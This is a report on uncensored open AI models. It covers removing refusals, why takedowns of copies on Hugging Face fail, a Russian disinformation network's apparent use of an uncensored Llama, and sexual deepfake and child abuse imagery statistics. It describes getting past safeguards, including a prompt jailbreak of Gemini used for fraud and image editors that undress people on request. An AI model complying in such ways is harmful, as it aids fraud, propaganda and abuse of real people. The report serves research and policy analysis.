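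Security testing is the clearest professional use for uncensored models. Companies pay testers to attack their systems, and the testers may need attack code that mainstream models won't produce. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026) describes a start-up that sells access to an uncensored model for this work and to developers who find mainstream models overcautious. The product still blocks text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were turning dangerous abilities into a business without any oversight.

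A researcher at a US counterterrorism centre told NPR that police can use an altered model to simulate a possible terrorist attack. In training courses, Guézennec puts the same question to a mainstream model and an uncensored one to show students what safety training does. Privacy is mainly a reason to run a model locally, whether or not it is uncensored. It becomes a reason to use an uncensored one when someone has lawful but sensitive material, such as a case file about a violent crime, that they can't send to a company and that an ordinary local model refuses to discuss.

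Some makers object to refusals in principle. The developer of the automatic removal program told NPR that a handful of large companies decide what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. He told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine". That describes the technical change fairly but largely leaves out who uses the models. NPR also reported that a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for the same removal program. Arditi, whose team discovered the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about such models.

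Other people make or share uncensored models for money. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, and about 71% of them charged through credits or subscriptions. Nearly half used models whose licences did not allow commercial use of this kind. Hobbyists and businesses also supply each other. One company in 10a Labs' study paid a well-known producer to make an uncensored model, and other people then copied it and published 73 versions.

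### What a takedown would leave behind

By 10a Labs' figures, there are 11,635 original and compressed files, counting each listing as one file. The three largest copiers published 4,205 of the compressed copies (2,905, 936 and 364), so removing those would leave 7,430 files.

| Takedown | Originals left | Copies left | Share of files left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,471 | 8,164 | 100% |
| Delete every original | 0 | 8,164 | 70% |
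| Remove the three largest copiers | 3,471 | 3,959 | 64% |
| Do both | 0 | 3,959 | 34% |

Deleting every original would require action against at least 1,055 accounts, and 70% of the files would remain. Removing three copiers' accounts would eliminate slightly more files with far less work, which is why 10a Labs calls copying the narrowest point in the system. But the originals would still be online, and other people could compress them again. Removing the accounts would also delete many other models. One of the three hosts more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which were among the copies in the study.

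The table counts files. The number of distinct models that would survive is harder to work out, because 10a Labs gives the average number of copies per original but not the share of originals that have at least one. If one original has four copies in different formats and another has none, deleting both originals removes only the second model from the site.

Files also differ greatly in how many people use them. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj estimated that compressed copies made up 47.5% of the collections he found but only 10.1% of downloads. That would make originals more important than 10a Labs suggests, but the download figure is probably too low. The account with the most downloads in his data, at 21.5% of the total, is the one that 10a Labs identifies as the largest copier of compressed models. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and left out the third of collections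 with unclear labels, which may explain the mismatch.

Sokhansanj found that five accounts served 60.6% of all tracked downloads and 20 served 85.8%. Removing these accounts would cut most users off from their usual source, at least until they found another.

The account that made the second-most copies in 10a Labs' study has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. Subtracting its 936 copies leaves 7,228, or 89% of the total. 10a Labs says the 936 copies still exist elsewhere, but does not show how many of them other people had copied before the account disappeared.

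Uncensored models can also survive a takedown on one host because other websites have copies. Lin and colleagues searched five other hosts and found 3,826 models that had come from Hugging Face, a third of the uncensored models in their study. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after one host banned about 5,000 image-generation models designed to imitate real people, users uploaded them to another.

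Producers can also replace altered models that hosts delete. Meta's and Alibaba's official models stay online, so anyone with the program that removes guardrails can make a new altered version. At the rate of early 2026, producers would need about ten months to publish as many originals as 10a Labs counted.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded copy

All the takedowns described so far remove files from a website, but they don't affect copies that people have already downloaded. A company can disable an old phone app if the app must connect to the company's servers before it runs. Model weights need no such connection and don't expire, and any compatible program can run them. A developer could add a permission check to its own software, but users can load the same weights into software without one.

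A host also can't ask everyone to delete their copies, because it may not know who has one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that third parties who republish a model often don't require the login that the original developer did. Even a complete list of downloaders would miss people who got the file from a friend on a memory stick.

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of the models in his study. Far fewer people downloaded them, because someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time. But even if only one download in a hundred left a file that somebody kept, there would be about 430,000 files on private machines, and anyone with one of them could put that model back online after a takedown.

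The restored model would work as well as the first, because digital copying loses nothing. A post on a Korean developers' forum (December 2026) describes a members-only archive whose users store open models on their own computers so that the models will outlast the sites that host them. At the end of November, the archive listed 33 items, 23 of them models without refusals. The post compares the digital fingerprints of all 33 with those of the source files on Hugging Face, and all match. The source collections were all still online on 1 December, so the members were preparing for takedowns that had not happened. The developer of the removal program told NPR that he was also working to keep it available if hosts began deleting altered models.

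The archive has far fewer models than the thousands on Hugging Face, and most people will never join an archive like it. A takedown can still make a model harder to find for people who haven't yet downloaded it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the resulting models to everyone goes further.

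Downloaded copies also become outdated. Criminals who want help breaking into well-defended systems will want newer models as defences improve, so slowing the spread of each new release could hinder them. But at the next election, a copy downloaded in 2025 will still be able to write a false report that a candidate has withdrawn.

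## How are uncensored models used for fake news, impersonation and fraud?

The best-documented case is CopyCop, a Russian network of imitation news sites. Its operators very likely ran an uncensored model on their own server to rewrite real news articles in bulk. The network's most famous stories mostly relied on forged documents and staged or faked videos, which people produced by other means. In many other cases of political deception and fraud, the language model is unknown, and the culprits may not have used one.

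### Who runs CopyCop

The American security company Recorded Future has tracked the network since 2024. Its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 sites that the operators set up in roughly the first nine months of 2025. At least 141 posed as French news outlets, 94 targeted Germany's federal election, and 35 posed as American news outlets. Others imitated the French public broadcaster, Armenia's Green Party and a grassroots movement for the independence of Alberta, in Canada. The groups listed in detail add up to at least 294, so the total of more than 300 is slightly rounded up.

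Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for one network. France's secretariat for defence and national security, the SGDSN, lists CopyCop's web addresses separately from Storm-1516's operations, which suggests that it uses "CopyCop" for only the websites and "Storm-1516" for the wider campaign. The difference matters because the evidence about an uncensored model concerns the websites.

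Recorded Future thinks it very likely that John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow in 2016, runs the sites. It names his backers as the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Russian documents obtained by a European intelligence service showed a GRU officer funding him, according to *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (Belton, 2024). The US Treasury sanctioned the think tank for directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 American election, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). The European Union sanctioned Dougan in December 2025.

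More evidence appeared on 10 November 2026, when hackers published messages, emails and files that they said came from Dougan's computers. According to Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*, the German newsroom CORRECTIV checked samples against other data, and one person confirmed sending an email in the collection. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that in 2022 and 2023 an alleged GRU officer regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake sites. Dougan denies that the leak is genuine, according to Voxpot's *Máme toho o Česku víc*, and has long denied any government ties.

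The chain of command above him is less certain. DFRLab notes that VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, corroborated the suspected officer's links to the campaign but could not confirm his direct involvement. The research group gnidaproject, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, sees signs in a different leak that Russia's Presidential Administration was also involved in the campaign.

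### The evidence for an uncensored Llama

In *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop's operators were then very likely using OpenAI's closed models. By September 2025, the company thought they had very likely moved to uncensored models on their own servers, and that the model was probably one of two popular altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

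That conclusion contains three claims: that the operators host a model themselves, that it is an uncensored Llama, and that it is one of those two versions. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

| Evidence | Self-hosted model | Uncensored Llama | Exact version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover model text in articles | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Dougan's own statements | Strong | Moderate | None |
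| Server traces and a script shown on video | Strong | None | None |
| Reports that the GRU paid for an AI server | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Popularity of the two versions | None | None | Weak |

The leftover text proves that a language model rewrote articles, but not which model. In February 2025 one of the fake American sites published an article that still contained the model's acknowledgement of a request to rewrite a text, along with a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2023. The closest cutoff of any Llama model is March 2023. Recorded Future notes that models often misstate their cutoff, which explains the mismatch but also makes the date poor evidence for any particular model. The company also calls the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others, although Meta released these separately.

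Dougan's own statements are better evidence. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on. In June he told French media that he used his own models rather than commercial services. He is in a position to know, but he also had reason to impress potential backers, and asking for training data doesn't show that he trained a model. He is also an inconsistent witness. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025) recounts that when the ratings company NewsGuard asked him about 139 French-language sites, he replied that he had never heard of them but was sure their news was accurate.

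Technical traces support his claim to host models himself. In March 2025, a web address linked to him showed a login page for software commonly used to chat with a model on one's own server. Footage from the French interview shows a script that starts a program for running models locally. Both tools work with many models, so neither shows that he used Llama.

It is harder to tell from the funding which model Dougan used. The Treasury and *The Washington Post* have linked the GRU to the funding of his AI server, but that server could run many different models. The leaked payment records for 2022 and 2023 can't show whether he used Llama 3, because Meta didn't release it until April 2024. Bernhard also describes a reconstruction, in the leaked data, of a program that Dougan built to spread AI-written articles in bulk. This strengthens the case that he automated the work, but such a program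 could use an open or a closed model.

Recorded Future chose its two candidates for the exact version largely because they were the most popular uncensored versions of the model that seemed to fit. It is reasonable to guess that a busy operator would pick a popular version that works, but he could have used any of thousands of others or altered one himself. The company writes "likely" in one passage and "potentially" in another. A day after the report came out, OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, presented the use of Llama 3 as fact.

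### Machine-written filler and human-made forgeries

Most articles on CopyCop's sites are real news that a model has rewritten. By March 2024 the operators had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting those on an older site of Dougan's, and a typical site added an article every hour. The model rewrote reports from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper *La Croix*, translating them where necessary and often giving them a political slant. Later American sites also carried entertainment, lifestyle and technology news. This filler makes a new site look like a working newspaper, so a false story published there seems to come from a real news outlet.

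The false stories are far fewer, and people put much more work into them. In April 2024 a fake London newspaper reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought a former home of King Charles for £20 million. One social media post about it got more than 250,000 views in a day. In 2025 the network published a forged document on Ukrainian presidential letterhead, a fake WhatsApp chat about plans to arrest French right-wing politicians, and an interview with a supposed member of a Mexican drug cartel who said Ukraine was selling him American weapons. Recorded Future believes the Moscow think tank probably prepared most of this material and Dougan some of it.

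Some of the videos are deepfakes, but others needed no AI. The network hired actors for staged videos, including one that falsely accused Kamala Harris of injuring a child in a hit-and-run, according to *NEW LEAK REVEALS HOW AMERICAN FUGITIVE HELPED RUSSIA INTERFERE* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter summarising other outlets' reporting.

CopyCop has used a model on at least one of its false stories, as well as on filler. In June 2025, two of its sites published an "exclusive" about an unprecedented Russian attack that was supposedly about to hit Ukraine. On one of them, the article ended with a model's note about the aims and tone of its rewrite. Somebody may still have written the original by hand.

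Removing the refusals may not have helped CopyCop much. Its operators had already used OpenAI's models to rewrite news with a partisan slant, which resembles ordinary editing. Unaltered open models also refuse misinformation requests less reliably than other harmful requests. Hosting the model themselves probably helped the operators more, because no company could read their requests or close their account. An unaltered Llama would have given them the same protection, though it might have refused some of the more openly propagandist requests.

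### What the altered model cost its operators

Recorded Future argues that the uncensored model made the operators' work harder. Their publishing software needed the headline and text of each article in separate labelled fields, and leftover text on the sites suggests that the model often failed to follow this format. The model also added remarks about its task, which the sites published with the articles. Recorded Future's explanation is plausible because removing refusals can damage a model's ability to follow instructions.

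There are other possible explanations for these mistakes. Small models like this one make them even when their refusals haven't been removed. The operators had made similar mistakes with OpenAI's models in 2024, when one site published more than 90 articles that still contained the instruction to rewrite them with a stance against the French government. No one has published error rates from before and after the switch. The only cause common to both periods is that nobody read the articles before publishing them.

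The errors gave researchers some of their best evidence, but they don't seem to have hindered the network's growth, perhaps because most people who see a false story on social media never read to the end of the article.

### Other campaigns, impersonation and fraud

Storm-1516 remained active in 2026. Hock reports that it tried to stir up voters before elections in the German states of Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. Shortly before the American midterm elections, YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) described fabricated claims against three Democratic candidates for the Senate. According to Uniting Now, the campaign used deepfakes, imitated real local television stations and falsely reported that a candidate in Maine had threatened his staff with an axe. It is not known which language model wrote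 any of the accompanying text.

Much impersonation doesn't depend on AI either, since anyone can copy a logo and a reporter's name. CopyCop's operators have copied the branding of the BBC and France Télévisions, and one of the sites that Recorded Future links to the network published a false article under the name of a real Romanian journalist. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian impersonation of trusted news organisations grew by 850% in a year, but because the tactic works without AI, that figure can't be taken as a measure of the effect of uncensored models.

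Several well-documented operations used closed models. OpenAI (2025) described one that used ChatGPT to write French articles praising Russia's role in Africa and English articles criticising Ukraine, and the company's image generator to make some of the illustrations. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) covers a more recent case, in which the users hid their location.

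Fraudsters have used closed models too. The security company Trend Micro describes a man with little technical skill who used prompts to get past the refusals of Google's Gemini. He then used it in a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which a fraudster promotes an asset to sell it at an inflated price. He reached about 17,000 subscribers and used 73 access keys that were probably stolen. His method would usually be called a prompt jailbreak because he had no access to Gemini's weights, although Trend Micro calls the model "abliterated". The case is therefore not evidence about uncensored open models.

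Closed models leave records with the company that hosts them, but outsiders can identify a local model only from mistakes in the published text, the user's own statements or a hack of the user's computer. These cases therefore don't show that deceivers prefer closed models. All three kinds of evidence were available for CopyCop, but a more careful operator who proofread the articles and avoided interviews could use the same model without anyone finding out.

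This problem is worse for private fraud, where the victim may have only a few messages or the memory of a phone call. Even a good recording of a cloned-voice scam wouldn't show which language model wrote the words, or whether the caller made them up. So the evidence that open models are used in fraud is mostly indirect. Such use is likely, given that altered models comply in tests and given the recommendation on a cybercrime forum, but neither shows how common it is or how much money victims have lost.

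### Does cheap text matter if few people read it?

Some sceptics argue that AI-written text changes little because propagandists were never short of text. In their view, the main limit is distribution, since a false story has an effect only if people see it. That takes an audience, well-known accounts to share the story, or money to pay for attention. Without these, extra articles written by a model would go unread.

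CopyCop is good evidence for this argument. Of its 35 new American sites, only six had carried the network's own false stories or been mentioned on social media when Recorded Future examined them. The other 29, or 83%, were republishing rewritten news. The stories that spread were made by people, and pro-Russian influencers and other Russian networks helped spread them. Uniting Now says that some of the influencers were paid, and a cheaper writing tool doesn't reduce that kind of expense.

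The network's stories can reach many people. Recorded Future says they routinely spread across several platforms and communities and get into mainstream media, and that celebrities or politicians have occasionally repeated them. These are the third, fourth and fifth categories of a six-category scale for influence operations. Recorded Future sells tools for monitoring such campaigns, so it benefits if they seem important, but others also rank this one highly. The Odessa Journal, citing NewsGuard, attributes 24 major false claims about the war in Ukraine in 2025 to Storm-1516, compared with 15 for the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik combined. These counts don't measure how many people believed the claims or how much the AI text contributed.

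The claim that the filler articles had a small audience is partly an assumption. The 19,000 articles from early 2024 would have needed only about 13 views each to match the 250,000 views of the post about King Charles's former home, and no public figures show whether they got them. The operators may know, because their early sites ran software that counted visitors.

Writing and distribution, which the sceptical argument also treats as separate, overlap in CopyCop's case. An influencer sharing a false story needs something to link to, and a site with months of ordinary-looking news is more convincing than an empty page. The operators register sites in batches, let a model fill them, and leave most of them idle until they need one. If a host shuts a site down, they have others ready, so the 29 unused American sites may be spares rather than failures. Before language models, the operators would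 have needed to pay writers or copy articles word for word, which is easier to detect.

The clearest effect of generated text has been to help the operators publish in new languages. In July 2025 they opened a group of sites under the name of an invented fact-checking organisation, with articles in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, none of which the network had used before. A campaign would once have needed a writer or translator for each language. But the Turkish and Ukrainian sites still carried their web template's sample title, "The World Times", and Recorded Future gives no evidence that they had found readers.

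A site without human readers may still influence people through search engines and chatbots that use its articles as sources. Dougan has described this as a goal, and Euromaidan Press reports that major AI models have repeated Storm-1516's fabricated stories. Other Russian operators have similar plans. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, examined 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and European sanctions. The files contain a plan for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, along with news outlets and sham think tanks, to shape chatbots' answers.

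If machine-written sites can influence chatbots' answers, volume matters more than the sceptics think, because a chatbot may treat the same claim on twenty sites as confirmation from twenty sources. The leaked files mainly show what the agency hoped to do, and it has good reason to promise a lot because it depends on government contracts. Testing the claim would require comparing chatbots' answers with and without these sites among their sources, since a chatbot that repeats a famous forgery may have picked it up from the influencers or news coverage instead.

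## How are open models used to make sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery?

People who make sexual deepfakes use open image and video generators, so they rarely need an uncensored language model. Most of these generators have no trained refusals to remove. Many users add a small file that makes the generator imitate a particular person. Researchers have counted tens of thousands of these files, but they know much less about how many images people make with them, or how much of the child sexual abuse material found online comes from open models rather than commercial services.

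### Why pictures differ from text

An image generator on a private computer lacks a chatbot's trained refusals, so its only guardrail is often the developer's choice of training pictures. Even careful selection has limits, because a generator can combine subjects it learned separately.

An adapter, a small add-on file that changes what a larger model produces, can also supply what the training pictures lacked. Most adapters have nothing to do with abuse, and artists use them to keep a drawing style or fictional character consistent. But an adapter can also add a real person's face and body, which lets a generator depict a private individual it otherwise couldn't because she wasn't in its training pictures. Uncensoring a language model, by contrast, only frees an ability the model already had.

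A sexual deepfake can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake, and even if it is shared only in one school's group chat. A false news report, by contrast, does damage only if people see it and believe it, which is why some sceptics think making such reports easier to produce matters little.

### Models made to imitate real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched a popular model-sharing site for image models that users had tagged as depicting a celebrity. By December 2024 there were 34,439, downloaded 14.9 million times in total. About 80% were tagged as the most common kind of adapter. The first appeared in November 2022, when the site opened, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the same month a company released a new open image model that was better and easier to adapt.

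The often-quoted finding that 96% of these models target women comes from a smaller set. Researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two well-known families of open image generators, on two hosting sites. They judged that 2,081 imitated an identifiable person, and 2,006 of those (96%) imitated a woman. (The paper gives a total of 2,083, but its rows add up to 2,081.) In the larger set, uploaders had tagged 6,883 of the celebrity models "female" and only 99 "male", although most had neither tag. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 imitated women, one imitated a man, and two imitated mixed groups.

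Many of the women are not conventional celebrities. More than 1,000 models had tags linking their subject to Instagram, and one of those subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers. None of the Hugging Face descriptions that the researchers read mentioned the subject's consent.

It is much less clear how many of the models are for sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could judge the models only by their names, tags and descriptions. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". In the smaller set, 257 of the 2,081 models (12%) had names that indicated both a real person and sexual content, usually because the person was an adult performer. These shares are probably too low, because uploaders had a reason not to state a model's purpose. The main site banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages but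 did not clearly ban models that could make them.

The 15 million downloads average about 433 per model, but the number of sexual images made could be far lower or far higher than 15 million. One person may download many models, some people never use the ones they download, and others may make thousands of pictures with a single file. The figure of 34,439 is the number of model files rather than victims, since several models may imitate the same actor, and it excludes anything that people share privately.

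A small group did much of the uploading. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. About half of those accounts had uploaded only one model, and one had uploaded 975. Money doesn't seem to have been the motive, since tips for all the models totaled roughly $1,500. The site later banned models of real people, but users moved them to another host. 404 Media links the ban to pressure from payment companies.

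### What a plain request can do

A person doesn't need an adapter to undress someone in a photograph, because image editors change a picture that the user supplies, which already shows the person's likeness. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, tested how readily open editors do this. On 25 June 2026, the group identified the nine models behind Hugging Face's highest-ranked image-editing demos, which are web pages where visitors can try a model without downloading it. It gave each model the same AI-generated picture of a woman and a short request to undress her. Seven of the nine did so.

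The seven models complied without a jailbreak. The testers used no disguised wording, false pretext or altered weights, so there was no guardrail to get past. By contrast, the unmodified language models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* answered about one unsafe prompt in five. The two tests used very different requests, but they show why studies of how easily people can remove refusals are a poor guide to image editors. AI Forensics used one picture and tried each model once, so the other two models may not refuse reliably. The result also may not hold for less prominent editors.

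The group also found that only 3% of the demos it audited showed any sign of checking their output. An outsider can't always detect a check, so the true share may be somewhat higher. These demos run on a website rather than on visitors' own computers, so their makers or the host could have added a filter even though the model's weights are public.

To find out what visitors ask for, AI Forensics put up a decoy demo that recorded requests and generated nothing. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, it received 1,081 submissions in a week, 73% of them sexual, although nothing on the page advertised it for adult use. AI Forensics says that 83% of the sexual requests, or about 61% of all submissions, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, that 95% targeted women, and that 6.7% targeted a minor. If the last figure is a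 share of the sexual requests, as Engadget reports, the demo received about 50 requests for child sexual abuse material that week.

These percentages count submissions rather than people, and some visitors may have sent the same request several times because the decoy never returned a picture. People with innocent requests may also have gone to better-known editors. AI Forensics says it may have misclassified some requests. The experiment is strong evidence that people who want such images look for them on an ordinary model host, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of all image editing there is sexual.

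### Do built-in safeguards make a difference?

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, October 2026) compared three standard open models that have built-in safety measures with two community variants. Hobbyists had retrained the variants to allow sexual content, and advertise them as able to produce explicit images. All external filters were off, so only what was inside each model could stop it from producing such images. If a developer's choice of training pictures works as a guardrail, the standard models should produce less sexual content than the retrained ones.

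An unaltered open language model wrote the test prompts by turning news captions into requests for sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise harmful pictures. Eight people rated 1,500 of the resulting images, and each image received at least four ratings. For images made from sexual prompts, the table shows the share that contained sexual content, first according to the raters and then according to a commercial filter that checked a larger set.

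| Model | Human raters | Automatic filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model A | 66% | 10.4% |
| Standard model B | 36% | 10.4% |
| Standard model C | 32% | 10.6% |
| Community variant D | 54% | 45.8% |
| Community variant E | 50% | 32.6% |

A standard model ranked highest with the raters, but both community variants scored far higher than the other models on the filter. The paper's abstract calls the community variants particularly vulnerable to sexual prompts, which fits the filter's results better than the raters'. The paper later says the variants had no clear advantage in the ratings for any category.

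The raters are the better guide to whether an image had any sexual content, because they agreed closely with one another and the filter missed about 70% of the images they marked as sexual. But they counted even mild content, so model A may have produced many suggestive images and the variants more explicit ones, which a filter would catch more easily. That would explain both columns, though the published results do not break down severity by model. Each of the raters' percentages is also based on about 50 images. The gap between 66% and 54% is six images and could easily be chance, but the gap between models A and C is too large to dismiss.

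Built-in safeguards therefore differ a good deal from one standard model to another, and a model labelled standard may still produce harmful images. The test did not cover deepfakes as such, because Giakoumoglou and colleagues did not ask the models to reproduce a private person's likeness. Realism also varied widely. The raters called 30.9% of one standard model's harmful images clearly realistic, compared with 1.7% for another. About three-quarters of one community variant's harmful images did not look real at all. The researchers point out that an unrealistic picture can still damage a reputation or cause distress.

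### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The longest series of figures on children comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse material online. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025 that were criminal under British law, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. The combined total of images and videos rose by 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

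These two facts can both be true only if the number of still images fell. The IWF's two-year total of 15,036 implies about 7,000 items for 2024, nearly all of them stills. Subtracting the videos from the 2025 total leaves 4,586 stills, about a third fewer than in 2024.

In autumn 2026, IWF (2026) announced a further rise, having found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025. The 2025 figure is slightly lower than the 4,586 obtained by subtraction, but the difference is too small to affect the trend.

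| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI-made material | 193 | 491 | Not in the update |
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not in the update |

These counts partly reflect how the IWF works. It says the number of videos depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports, as well as on how much exists. An analyst who finds one large collection can add hundreds of items in a day. The number of reports containing AI-made material rose by 154% from 2024 to 2025, but the number of items barely grew, because each report led to about 36 items on average in 2024 and about 16 in 2025.

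The figures also don't show how many children are depicted, because creators sometimes make large sets of images of the same child, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. They don't estimate the total amount of material either, because much of it stays on private devices or moves through encrypted channels that the IWF can't see. AI-made items are still a small part of all the abuse material its analysts deal with.

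Despite these problems, the rise in video is probably real. A change in search effort could double or triple a count, but only an extraordinary change could raise it from 13 to 3,443 while the number of stills fell. Developers also released several capable video generators during 2025. The 40% rise in still images is less certain. It compares six months of 2026 with all of 2025, so it understates the growth in the monthly rate, which almost tripled. But the 2025 figure was unusually low. The 2026 rate, roughly 1,050 images a month, is about 80% above that of 2024.

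### How much comes from open models?

IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source systems as the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. It bases this on what analysts see in offenders' online discussions, and gives no measured share. A share would be hard to measure because files only sometimes contain details of the model that made them, and people can often remove those details. The IWF is more careful about video, saying that the new open generators "may" have contributed to the rise. It adds that offenders may have moved from still images to video, a shift its analysts have noticed but the IWF doesn't record.

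The adapters are firmer evidence that offenders use open models. In December 2025 IWF analysts found 202 models on a single offenders' forum, some of them made to imitate known victims of abuse. Such an adapter works only when combined with a generator's weights, which in practice means an open model. So offenders certainly use open models for some of this material, but nobody has established whether open models account for most of it, or how much less would exist without them.

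Closed services can also produce abusive images on a very large scale. The Applied Social Media Lab (2026), a Harvard research group, cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok generated 3 million sexualised images of adults and children within days in late 2025, after the social network X built Grok's image editing into its main interface. The figure isn't comparable to the IWF's, because "sexualised" covers much more than nudity or illegal material. But it does show that a company with every guardrail available can fail to use them, and that giving millions of people easy access to a tool may matter more than publishing its weights.

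Grok's owner could at least switch off the feature, unlike the developer of a generator that people have already downloaded.

Websites and apps that offer to undress a person in a photograph fall between these two cases. The Applied Social Media Lab cites a 2025 study in which three major search engines led to such services within the first 20 results. Customers don't run the model themselves and may not know what kind it is, and operators rarely say. Many of these services could be running open models with no filter, in which case open release would contribute more to sexual deepfakes than it appears to.

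### The harm to victims

Sexual deepfakes place real people in fake scenes. Victims describe fear, shame and damage to their work and relationships, and some women post less or leave social media to avoid becoming targets. A victim can't prove that every copy is gone. If somebody has made an adapter that generates her likeness, deleting the pictures doesn't stop its users from making new ones, and nobody can recall the adapter from the computers it has reached.

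Much of this abuse happens among people who know one another. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. The IWF describes a Spanish case involving undressing apps, in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims in 2023 and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images. In South Korea in 2024, thousands of deepfakes circulated in networks that covered more than 200 schools and universities. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. The IWF doesn't say which models generated the images in either country.

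British children can report sexual images of themselves to a confidential service that the IWF runs with the charity Childline. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) and CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) describe a growing number of children who say the images are fake. There were 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. The figures don't include children who are too ashamed to report or who never learn that an image exists.

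AI-made material also harms victims of real abuse. Offenders have used photographs of known victims to train adapters, and the IWF gives the example of a woman now in her twenties whose abuse ended when she was eight. The photographs were already circulating, and strangers can now make new images of her as a child, showing things that never took place.

In a 2017 Canadian survey that the IWF cites, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been photographed said they constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. Two-thirds named the endless circulation of the images as a central source of their trauma. The survey predates modern image generators, but a tool that keeps adding to the images in circulation gives survivors more reason to fear being recognised.

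The IWF finds no evidence for the claim that wholly artificial material could protect children by giving offenders a substitute, and it argues that such material strengthens sexual interest in children. It cites a Finnish survey of 5,171 people, in which 44% said that viewing abuse material had made them think about seeking contact with a child and 37% said they had sought it. Those answers show that viewing and contact often go together, but not how much one causes the other, and the survey did not treat AI-made images separately. The claim that wholly artificial material has no victim is more clearly wrong when the material imitates a real child or draws on photographs of one, as much of what the IWF sees does.

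Realistic fakes also make it harder to help other children. IWF analysts say they can sometimes tell that an image is artificial only because they recognise the child and know the scene never happened. When they don't recognise the child, they may be unable to tell whether someone needs rescuing. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) also describes offenders who are caught with genuine evidence of abuse and claim that a computer made it.

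## Can developers build guardrails that survive release?

Developers can make some dangerous knowledge hard to restore to a model, but nobody has yet built refusals that reliably withstand a determined user with a copy of the weights. Leaving material out of the training data has held up best in tests, and it suits specialist knowledge that few users need. Leaving material out does little to prevent fake news or fake pictures of real people, because a model uses ordinary abilities to make both.

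### Training a model to resist tampering

Changing a model's weights can undo ordinary refusal training. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the refusals survive such changes. In one common version, the developer imitates an attack during training, checks whether the altered model still refuses, and adjusts the original weights until it does. Other versions scramble the model's internal signals on dangerous subjects, or arrange the weights so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins the model's general ability.

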